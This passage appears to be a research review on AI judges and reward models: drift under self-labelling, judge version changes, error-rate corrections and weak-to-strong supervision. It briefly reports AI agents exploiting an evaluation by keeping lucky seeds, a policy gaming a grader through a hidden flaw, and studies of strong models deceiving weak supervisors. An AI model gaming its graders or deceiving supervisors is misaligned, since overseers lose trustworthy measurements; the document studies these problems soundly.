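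The failed version of SAVE shows how easily self-labelling can go wrong. Replacing the learned anchor with the average score of the 16 answers lowered the reward model's accuracy from 76.0% to 68.6%, even though the anchor's purpose is to predict that average. The loss was much larger than the gain from any version of SAVE. Wang and colleagues could see the drop because the benchmarks have labels from outside the loop. A developer who watched only the reward model's scores on the policy's answers could have missed it.

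*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* borrows the term "performatively stable" for a reward model that stays the same when a developer trains a policy against it and then retrains it on that policy's answers. If the answers have correct outside labels, stability means that the policy has stopped finding errors that retraining could fix. If the reward model labels the answers itself, it can also stay the same whether its opinions are right or wrong, so agreement between grader and policy is weak evidence that the grades are correct. Even with good labels, the paper notes, repeated rounds may not reach a stable point, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy.

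An outside source of truth limits this drift only as far as the source is sound. ECHO's critic and agent both learn from the same task score, and the researchers warn that both may learn any bias in it. The critic would then get better at giving advice that satisfies the scoring program, and the agent would get better at following it. Reweighting avoids the feedback loop because its labels never change, but it cannot teach a reward model about kinds of mistakes that no old answer contains. None of these experiments varied the proportion of outside labels in an otherwise self-labelled loop, so they do not show how few new labels would keep a grader and its policy from drifting.

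## Is a newer judge a better one, and how can an outdated one be detected?

Newer AI judges are often more accurate than the ones they replace, but not always, and changing the judge can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. However, an old judge may grade a new model's answers less accurately, and its scores alone won't show this. To find out, a developer needs correct labels for some of the new model's answers.

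### Eighteen tests of judge upgrades

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) compares two series of judges. One is four sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters), and the other is four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, from M2 to M2.7. The Qwen3 series shows the effect of using a larger judge, while the MiniMax series is closer to what a developer gets when a provider updates its model.

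The judges picked the better of two answers in three datasets. LLMBar has 419 pairs in which surface features can mislead the judge, PandaLM has 894 usable pairs, and the third is a sample of 1,997 votes from Chatbot Arena. In a fourth dataset, the judges graded 200 answers to technical questions on a three-level scale. Each of the two series has three steps between neighbouring judges, so the three datasets of pairs gave 18 tests. Yang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, because 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive by chance.

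Only two steps remained significant after the correction, both from the 1.7-billion-parameter to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one on LLMBar and one on Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 0.463, no better than guessing, to 0.617. Consecutive MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 0.022, and none of their nine tests was significant even before the correction. However, these tests could easily miss a small improvement, since a difference of 0.022 on LLMBar's 419 pairs is only about nine verdicts.

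Whether a larger judge was better depended on the dataset. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 0.463 to 0.678 on LLMBar but fell from 0.779 to 0.769 on PandaLM, which has a broader mix of questions. On the technical answers, the share of grades that exactly matched the correct one fell from 0.595 to 0.530.

Stronger judges were also less biased, though some bias remained. Reversing the order of the two LLMBar answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. M2.7, the newest MiniMax model, had the highest rate in that range.

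### When a new version scores differently

A developer who uses a judge through a provider's interface can't be sure that the model behind it stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using downloadable models and fixing the exact revision of each. They had consecutive versions from three model families score the same research proposals, taken from machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and identified their flaws.

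The researchers set aside 48 proposals as a test set, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones, and used the others to check whether the results held more widely. They later ran the same test on two pairs of commercial models. In the table, score changes are in standard deviations. Separation measures how far apart a judge scores clean and flawed proposals, so higher is better.

| Old and new judge | Score change, test set | Score change, other proposals | Separation, old → new |
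|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 higher | 0.33 higher | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 lower | 0.11 lower | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 higher | 0.45 higher | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.45 lower | 0.73 lower | 3.52 → 3.11 |
| DeepSeek flash → pro | 0.42 higher | Not tested | 1.78 → 2.12 |

Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. It did not hold in their study, where three of the five replacements gave higher scores than the judges they replaced. Three of the five were better at separating clean from flawed proposals. Five cases are too few to say how often upgrades help, and the DeepSeek replacement was a larger model in the same line, not a later version.

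Replacing the old Mistral judge with Mistral 3.2 broke the scoring. The new version gave 93% of the proposals outside the test set the same score, and 86% of pairs were tied. Its written reasons were still sound and specific to each proposal, with very little shared wording, and every output was in the right format. When the researchers asked only for a list of defects, Mistral 3.2 listed slightly more in flawed proposals (8.75 on average) than in clean ones (8.0), whereas the old version had listed fewer in the flawed ones. A developer who read a sample of the new judge's explanations would probably have approved it.

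This failure would be serious in training, because a policy learns almost nothing when most of its answers get the same score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of test-set scores at the most common value from 90% to 65%. The collapse didn't occur when the same judge scored 48 code-review items, so a test on code would have missed it.

In the study, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when Mistral 3.2 replaced Mistral 3.1. But rankings also change when the same version scores the proposals again, because its output varies from run to run. Changing the version added about 14 percentage points to this ordinary turnover for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

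A newer judge might score differently from an older one because it knows more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving both versions the same facts about each proposal and, as a placebo, irrelevant facts in the same format. If knowledge explained the difference, only the real facts would bring the two versions' scores together. The real facts closed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which chance could explain, while the placebo closed it by 0.11 to 0.17. The small effect of the real facts therefore came from adding a block of text to the prompt. The facts covered only about 5% of the flaws that reviewers had found, so better information might still have narrowed the gap.

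The remedy depends on how the scores have changed. If the new judge scores everything half a point higher, the developer can subtract half a point. That doesn't work if the new judge ranks the proposals differently. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones 0.43 higher, so no single adjustment corrects both. In that case the developer has to rescore the old work with the new judge or keep the old judge. If the judge now gives everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it, because no adjustment can recover the lost differences.

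Zhang and Yang suggest checking for these problems with about 200 judge calls on a labelled test set before switching. They would reject a judge that gives more than half of the items the same score or separates clean from flawed items by less than 0.30. Mistral 3.2 clearly fails the first test but only narrowly fails the second, which it failed in just 51% of resamples of the test set. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing much of the data, so the two commercial pairs are the only independent check, and neither contained a collapsed judge.

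### Did the model change, or the judge?

A provider can also withdraw a judge in the middle of a project. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent for long everyday tasks and tests it on AgentIF-OneDay, a benchmark of 104 tasks such as researching a topic and producing a report or spreadsheet. In March, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored one run at 80.39%. That judge was no longer available for the final experiments, so its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the same run with the same settings and gave it 77.27%.

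The agent's work hadn't changed, so the change of judge caused the whole 3.12-point drop. The new judge was usually stricter. It opened a spreadsheet when the old judge had accepted the agent's summary, and it required a cost comparison to cover every mobile operator when the old judge had accepted an example. In one case it gave credit that the old judge had withheld. Some of this looks like better judging, but the researchers had no human labels for the disputed points.

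The benchmark's published scores for other agents came from the old judge. The researchers therefore argue that their agent's final score of 82.1% understates its lead over the best published rival, which scored 79.9%. That seems plausible, but the 3.12-point drop under the new judge was measured with the agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the final score was measured with it running on GLM-5.2. The new judge may not lower both models' scores by the same amount.

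When a live product's scores fall, a developer usually can't rescore everything with an old judge to find the cause. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes mixing a fixed set of human-labelled answers into the judge's normal work. These answers and labels never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

It is hard to tell when a shift is large enough to matter. A common approach is to test the most recent scores each time a new one arrives and raise an alarm if the result is significant at the 5% level. This often raises false alarms because every test is another chance for one. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. In Li's experiments, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

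Li's method works like a set of bets that the judge has changed. Each stake starts at 1 and grows when the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts from its original value. If the judge hasn't changed, the stakes don't grow on average, and each has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however often the developer checks. With five scoring criteria and a bet in each direction (more lenient or stricter), ten bets run at once, so raising an alarm at 200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

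In 60 simulated runs, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash without giving the monitoring system any notice. The system correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60. When the change was a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. The other 10 show that a changed judge can trigger the alarm for a worse product before it has graded enough fixed answers to reveal the real cause. Grading them more often reduces this risk but costs more.

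A fixed set of answers can't show that a judge is out of date. Suppose a developer releases a new policy and keeps the same judge. The judge's scores on the fixed answers stay the same even if it accepts twice as many mistakes from the new policy as from the old one, because none of those answers contain the new policy's mistakes.

### Testing an old judge on new answers

The most direct way to test a judge is to sample answers from the new policy, have people or a reliable program label them, and compare the judge's verdicts with the labels. Running a replacement judge on the same answers shows whether switching would help. A smaller set of older answers shows whether the replacement still grades earlier models well, as the retrained judges in the shelf-life experiment mostly did.

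The developer should measure accuracy on correct and incorrect answers separately, because high overall accuracy can hide a growing failure to catch errors. If 90% of the answers are correct, for example, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate.

As the policy improves, wrong answers become rarer, so a developer has to label more answers to measure how often the judge accepts wrong ones. Suppose the judge used to accept 20% of wrong answers and now accepts 35%. With 40 wrong answers in the sample, the 95% margin of error on the new rate is about 15 points, so the developer could easily miss the change. With 200, it is about 7 points. If the new policy is right 90% of the time, finding 200 wrong answers takes about 2,000 labels. Choosing harder questions reduces the number of labels needed, but the judge's error rate on those may differ from its rate in normal use.

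Breaking accuracy down by type of mistake gives a better idea of how a judge will do on a new model. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured judges under eight conditions. Four were types of error: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim and an omitted qualification. Three tested whether the judge still picked the better answer after a change in style, length or order, and one tested whether its explanation supported its verdict.

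On 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy of seven judges, at 76.3%. It picked the better answer in 80.8% of pairs with an invented fact but only 36.7% of pairs with an omission. Llama-3.3-70B ranked third from last overall but did best on omissions, at 56.7%. There were only 30 omission pairs, so the exact order is uncertain, but the result still shows that overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge catches omissions.

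These differences matter when a new model makes a different mix of errors from the old one. Suppose half of the old model's errors are invented facts and half are omissions. A judge with Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on each type would pick the better answer in about 59% of such pairs. If the new model invents fewer facts, so that omissions make up 80% of its errors, the figure falls to about 46%, even though the judge is no worse at either type. Li and colleagues created the errors artificially, so a developer would still need to find out which errors the new model makes.

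Disagreement among several graders is a warning sign that requires no labels. When two graders give different yes-or-no verdicts on an answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 24% of the new model's answers, their error rates must add up to at least 24%, so at least one grader is wrong on 12% or more of the answers. A rise in disagreement from one model to the next is therefore a good reason to collect labels, starting with the disputed answers. This check may work better than the 2023 detector of unfamiliar inputs, which was too weak to identify individual answers reliably.

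Agreement is much less informative, because graders can share the same mistakes. When Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from one judge, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar. Taking a majority of five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482. Panels of different model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The graders should therefore come from different developers, and a developer should still label some of the answers on which they all agree.

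### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct a model's overall pass rate without replacing the judge. Let the true positive rate be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate that the judge reports is then:

observed pass rate = true pass rate × true positive rate + (1 − true pass rate) × false positive rate

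Solving for the true pass rate gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 passes 70% of a model's answers. The true pass rate is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 71%, which is close to 70% because the judge's two kinds of error almost cancel out.

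Suppose the developer measured these rates on an older model, but the judge accepts 35% of the new model's wrong answers. The new model's true pass rate is then (0.70 − 0.35)/(0.9 − 0.35), or about 64%. Using the old rates overstates it by almost 8 percentage points.

An outdated correction can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose the old model is right 60% of the time and the new one 57%, and the judge's false positive rate is 0.2 on the old model's answers but 0.35 on the new model's. The judge passes 62% of the old model's answers and 66% of the new model's. Correcting both pass rates with the old error rates gives estimated accuracies of 60% and 66%, so the new model looks 6 points better when it is 3 points worse.

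The correction still works if the new model is right more or less often, as long as the judge accepts the same share of correct answers and the same share of wrong ones as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests whether these shares stay the same from one model to another, using two judges on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. It measures judge quality as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that is no better than guessing.

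The judge Gemma 4 31B had similar quality on both models' mathematics answers, 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5, but on biology answers its quality was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. The other judge, Mistral Large, also did much worse on Gemma 3's biology answers, so a judge's difficulty with its own family can't be the whole explanation. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Error rates that hold for one subject and one pair of models may therefore not hold for others.

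The correction also divides by the judge's quality, so a poor judge magnifies any error in the observed pass rate. An error of 1 point becomes 1.4 points when the quality is 0.7 and 5.6 points when it is 0.18. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting both models with shared error rates was worse than not correcting when the judge's quality was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other. He recommends measuring the judge's quality separately for each model before relying on the correction.

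Another method, PPI++, starts with the human-labelled pass rate on a sample of the new model's answers. It then adds a weighted correction, which is the judge's pass rate on all the answers minus its pass rate on the sample, multiplied by a weight. It doesn't use the judge's error rates. Suppose people pass 62% of the sample, while the judge passes 68% of the sample and 70% of all the answers. With a weight of 0.5 on the judge, the estimate is 62 + 0.5 × (70 − 68), or 63%. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable than the shared correction, but it needs human labels for every model.

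### Bounding the error rates instead of assuming them

With few human labels, a developer may know a judge's error rates only roughly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each rate instead of a single figure. Its method searches for the failure rate, and the judge error rates within those ranges, that together best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts.

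The ranges come from a small sample that both people and the judge have labelled. In this method a "positive" is a failure, so the true positive rate is the share of bad answers that the judge catches. If the judge catches 32 of 40 bad answers, the range for this rate is about 0.71 to 0.86. If it catches 320 of 400, the range narrows to about 0.78 to 0.82. These are 75% ranges, so they are narrower than the usual 95% ranges and will miss the true rate more often. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting small bias because narrower ranges make the estimate less sensitive to chance.

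On two datasets of toxic or unsafe text, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the strongest alternatives. A version that set separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence had an error up to about 30% lower, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. Because the errors are squared, a 30% reduction makes the typical error only about 16% smaller.

If the ranges are wrong, grading more answers does not remove the bias. When a model rarely fails, the range for the share of good answers that the judge wrongly marks as failures matters more, because most answers are good. At a failure rate of 10%, an error in that share distorts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the share of failures the judge catches.

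The ranges also have to come from labels on the model under test. Thousands of labels on last year's model would give very narrow ranges, but those ranges would describe how the judge handled that model's mistakes. If the judge misses more of the new model's failures, the narrow ranges would keep the estimate close to the wrong answer. A few dozen new labels would give wider ranges that at least allow for the change.

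## Can an old grader's labels train a stronger new one?

A developer can still use an outdated grader to label training data for its replacement. A stronger reward model trained on a weaker model's labels usually ends up more accurate than the weaker model. The improvement has ranged from about a tenth to nearly all of what correct labels would have given. Almost all of this evidence comes from measuring accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, and researchers know much less about what happens when a policy trains against the new reward model.

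### How much of the gap do weak labels recover?

Researchers call this arrangement weak-to-strong supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for a problem people may one day face, supervising models more capable than themselves. They tested whether a small model could supervise a large one.

The experiment needs three models. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, and this weak supervisor then labels new examples. A large model, the strong student, trains only on the supervisor's labels. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels and gives the ceiling, the accuracy the student could have reached with perfect supervision. The result is the performance gap recovered:

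performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is 65% accurate, the student 68% and the ceiling 75%, the student has recovered 3 of the 10 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 30%. A student only as accurate as its supervisor recovers 0%, and one that matches the ceiling recovers 100%.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested them on 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles, and the preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

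| Task | Recovery with plain training | Effect of the best added method |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at some small gaps | Intermediate models: higher recovery, especially for larger students |
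| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on unlabelled answers: 10 to 20 points higher |

Reward modelling is the task closest to replacing a grader, and its students recovered the smallest share of the accuracy gap between supervisor and ceiling. At 10% recovery, a supervisor with 65% accuracy and a ceiling of 75% would produce a student with 66%.

The confidence term rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, explains that the term's simplest form amounts to training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's current verdict. For example, if the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student leans towards true, which counts as 1, equal weights give a training target of 0.5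 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1, or 65%. The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small.

For chess, the researchers closed the gap in stages. The weakest model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next. The same approach brought only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Reward modelling improved when the student was trained to predict the text of the answers before it saw any weak labels. This step used both answers in each pair and ignored which one people had preferred. Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so the comparison was fair. However, some of the answers came from people or from stronger models, so their text may have helped the student in ways that a supervisor's labels would not. Stopping training at the best moment raised recovery further, to between 30% and 40%,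 but finding that moment required correct labels.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

A student can outperform its supervisor only if it fails to learn some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to indicate which task to apply it to. In EleutherAI's version of this idea, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior beliefs are closer to the truth.

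In the OpenAI experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Still, students copied many errors. Suppose a supervisor is 65% accurate, mislabeling 350 of 1,000 pairs. The student might repeat 270 of these errors, correct 80 and make 50 new ones. It would then be 68% accurate but agree with its supervisor on 87% of pairs. Burns and colleagues found that, with plain training on all three kinds of task, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were correct, often by a noticeable margin.

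More training can undo the gain. When the gap between the two models was wide, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training the student for too long, and finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective.

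EleutherAI trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama student on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor. The student did better than its supervisor on all 21 informative language datasets. The team then had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this didn't consistently help, and neither did most of the other changes they tried. They conclude that even when a student generalises well, confirming it requires a more reliable source of truth.

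Results from 2023 also may not hold for a modern successor. Burns and colleagues warned that their students had not been trained to imitate weak models, whereas future models will probably be good at predicting their human supervisors. Similarly, a successor trained on a lot of text from older models may find an old grader's errors easier to copy.

### Better recovery on preference data

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report much higher recovery on chat preferences in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers, who were working on a project for Anthropic, spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 97% in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

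The agents' methods mostly combined the weak labels with what the strong model already knew. One method asked the strong model, before any fine-tuning, which answer in each pair it preferred, using several prompts and showing the answers in both orders. It then estimated how reliable the weak supervisor was on different kinds of pair and used Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's labels with the strong model's preferences. Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 30% chance of being better, and the supervisor prefers A. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on such pairs, whichever answer is better, the combined probability that A is better is 50%. If it is right 90% of the time, the probability is about 79%. The method trained a student on these combined labels, used the student's predictions to improve the labels, and repeated both steps. It recovered 78% of the gap.

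Wen and colleagues applied this method to preference data for Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out these preferences well, because they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token. The model may therefore have had knowledge that could have corrected the labels but that the training method didn't reach.

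The best method transferred to separate mathematics and coding datasets. Another transferred to mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's initial verdicts were much weaker.

The 97% figure may also overstate the progress. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the researchers caught them exploiting the evaluation, including by trying many random seeds and keeping the ones that scored well. Keeping the best of many attempts can raise a score without improving the method.

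### Do the gains survive a change of preference data?

A new reward model will also have to grade requests and answers unlike those in its training data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three preference datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about avoiding harm (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised one with 8 billion.

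For each dataset, the supervisor trained on correct labels for half of the training pairs and then labelled the other half for the student. The researchers tested the student on the same dataset and on the two others in its category. With six datasets and two model families, this gave 12 tests on the same dataset and 24 transfer tests on the others.

Le and colleagues conclude that a student's success on the dataset it was trained on often doesn't carry over to other datasets. Their results partly support this. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL. However, students from plain weak-to-strong training beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfer tests, and their average lead was 2.4 points on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.2 on the datasets they were trained on.

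The bigger problem was low accuracy on unfamiliar data. The Llama student trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 was 75.7% accurate on HelpSteer3 but 54.4% accurate on Anthropic Helpful, only slightly better than guessing. The same model trained on correct labels for Anthropic Helpful scored 72.6% on that dataset, 18.2 points higher than the student. Training on correct HelpSteer3 labels would have given 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, so about 11.7 points of the gap came from the change of dataset and 6.6 from the weak labels.

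Averaged over all 24 transfer tests, the gap was 6.4 points, and weak supervision accounted for only 1.15 of them. The rest would have remained even if people had labelled all the training pairs correctly. The datasets differ in prompts, answer styles and labelling rules, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the drop. It also didn't test the exact situation a successor creates, in which the old grader labels answers unlike the ones it trained on.

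#### A recovery of 1,537.5%

In one test, the student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap. Le and colleagues had trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence term. The supervisor was 87.97% accurate, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 89.20%:

(89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375

The test set has 1,222 pairs, so the ceiling's lead over the supervisor was equivalent to one pair and the student's lead to about 15. Dividing 15 by 1 gives a very large recovery percentage even though the student's improvement was ordinary. Accuracies also varied by about half a point or more between training runs, so the ceiling's 0.08-point lead is indistinguishable from zero. If the ceiling had been 87.90%, with the other figures unchanged, the recovery would have been about −1,760%.

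The metric therefore only makes sense when correct labels would clearly have helped. The same student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on the dataset it was trained on, but was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless. Anyone comparing methods should look at the accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, especially when the supervisor is already close to the ceiling.

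#### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels replaces some of the student's general knowledge with features specific to one dataset. Their remedy, called anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and penalises the student when its internal states move away from the copy's:

loss = preference loss + λ × drift

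The preference loss pushes the student towards the supervisor's labels. Drift is the average squared difference between the two models' last-layer internal states over the tokens of the answers. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On unfamiliar datasets, anchoring reduced the average accuracy lost to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it barely affected the larger loss from the change of dataset. In one of the hardest cases, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored student was slightly better than its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but 2.6 points worse on Anthropic Helpful. A student trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels also did worse than the supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

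Anchoring added about 14% to training time in one representative run. The smallest of the three values of λ worked best, so an even weaker penalty might improve results further. Le and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of four answers to prompts from UltraFeedback. On average, the anchored models chose correctly 2.2 percentage points more often than the plain ones. Picking the best of four is a mild form of optimisation, and Le and colleagues left reinforcement learning for future work.

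### Fitting labels is different from optimising a score

These experiments say little about training a policy directly against an old grader. A student that learns from weak labels sees a fixed set of pairs. For each pair, training uses the penalty

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

where q is the supervisor's probability that answer 1 is better and p is the student's. A mistake by the supervisor affects only the pairs on which it occurs. If most of the other labels point towards a rule the student already half knows, the student may learn the rule and miss the mistake.

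A rare grading mistake may have little effect on a student trained on the grader's labels but a large effect on a policy trained with reinforcement learning, because the policy chooses which answers the grader sees. Suppose an old grader scores ordinary proofs 1 and proofs with a particular hidden flaw 2, and that the flaw appears in 2% of the new model's proofs. A student learning from these labels sees few examples of the flaw and may treat them as noise. A policy trained against the grader starts with an average score of 1.02 and can reach 2 by including the flaw every time.

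A student trained on a supervisor's labels can generalise past the supervisor's errors because this training doesn't reward finding them, whereas reinforcement learning against the supervisor does. This is the case for using the old grader only to label data, then training a new reward model on those labels and using that model to train the policy. The new reward model may avoid some of the old grader's errors, but it will still have errors, so overoptimisation remains possible.

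### The handover, step by step

In a handover, the new model writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and the old grader labels them. The grader will probably be less accurate on these answers than on the older ones it was trained on, as Singh and colleagues found for judges of olympiad mathematics. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided this loss because their supervisors labelled held-out examples of the same tasks they had trained on. A handover may therefore begin with worse labels than their experiments suggest.

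The form of the labels also matters. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the weak reward model marks the higher-scoring answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Le and colleagues instead trained the student on the weak model's probability that one answer is better than the other. If an old grader scores two answers at 2.3 and 2.2, a chosen-or-rejected label marks the first as the winner without recording how narrow the gap was. The probability label would be only 52%, which reflects how close the scores were.

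Next, the developer copies the new model, turns the copy into a reward model and trains it on the labels. This can reduce errors because the new model may have learned things the old grader hadn't. In an early test with artificial mistakes, Burns and colleagues found better generalisation when the supervisor's errors were harder for the student to imitate. An old grader that can't check a calculation might label pairs that depend on it almost at random, which gives the student no pattern to copy. If the grader favours long answers, its labels follow a simple rule that the student can easily learn. The new reward model will also keep errors that the old grader and the new model share.

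Finally, the policy trains against the new reward model. This step can't correct the reward model, and it can magnify any preference for length that remains from the previous step. A gain in accuracy from 65% to 68% doesn't guarantee a better policy, since more accurate judges often trained worse policies in the creative-writing experiments.

A developer could correctly label a few hundred of the new pairs and use them to decide when to stop training the reward model and to check whether it beats the old grader. This would take far less work than labelling the whole dataset. These labels would not show how the reward model behaves once the policy starts to exploit it, so the developer would need more correct labels during reinforcement learning.

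No published experiment seems to have tested the whole handover. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and left reinforcement learning against it to future work. The closest attempt is *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026). In one of its four setups, the researchers trained a reward model on human labels and used it to train a weak policy by reinforcement learning. The weak policy relabelled a second set of pairs, a new reward model learned from those labels, and a strong policy trained against the new reward model.

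Osooli and colleagues' experiment differs from a handover in several ways. The weak policy produced the labels, rather than the reward model that had trained it, and the answer pairs came from existing safety and chat datasets, not from the strong model. The researchers evaluated the strong policy by the probabilities it gave to answers in held-out pairs labelled by people. This measures which existing answers the policy favours, but not whether its own answers got worse as its reward rose.

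### Mistakes the old grader can't check

Average accuracy can hide errors on the questions where the old grader is least able to help. Osooli and colleagues looked for cases in which the strong model was confidently wrong and the weak model was unsure. They calculated each model's confidence in the answer that people preferred as

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ2 − ℓ1))

where ℓ1 is the average log probability per token that the model gives to the preferred answer and ℓ2 is the same average for the other answer. If ℓ1 is −1.5 and ℓ2 is −0.7, the confidence is 0.31, so the model favours the wrong answer. If the weak model's confidence on the same pair is 0.48, its label is almost a coin toss.

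The paper calls the share of the strong model's errors that fit this pattern "blind-spot deception". The measure detects only confident errors, not intent to deceive. Because it is a share of errors, it can also rise while the model improves. For example, a model with 200 errors, 50 in blind spots, scores 25%, while a better model with 100 errors, 40 in blind spots, scores 40%.

Across the four setups and two datasets, the variance of the strong model's confidence had the strongest association with this kind of error. Osooli and colleagues propose using it as an early warning. Part of the association is probably built in, because a model whose confidence varies more will be far from 0.5 more often, including when it is wrong.

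Disagreement between the two models is harder to interpret. It could mean that the student has corrected its supervisor or that it has made new mistakes. Osooli and colleagues prove an upper limit on the strong model's error that rises with disagreement:

strong model's error ≤ (√(weak model's error) + √(disagreement))²

If the weak model's error is 0.04 and its disagreement with the strong model is 0.01, the strong model's error could be as high as 0.09. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is instead lower than the weak model's by at least the amount of their disagreement, which here would make it at most 0.03. The two papers measure error differently, so this comparison is only illustrative. A developer who sees the new reward model disagree with the old grader needs correct labels on the disputed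 pairs to know which case applies.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines a more worrying possibility, that a strong student might behave as intended on subjects its supervisor understands but misbehave on subjects only the student understands. In its experiments, strong students were usually less harmful than their supervisors. But their scores on a measure of this deception rose as the capability gap widened, even when nothing in the training data gave them a competing goal.

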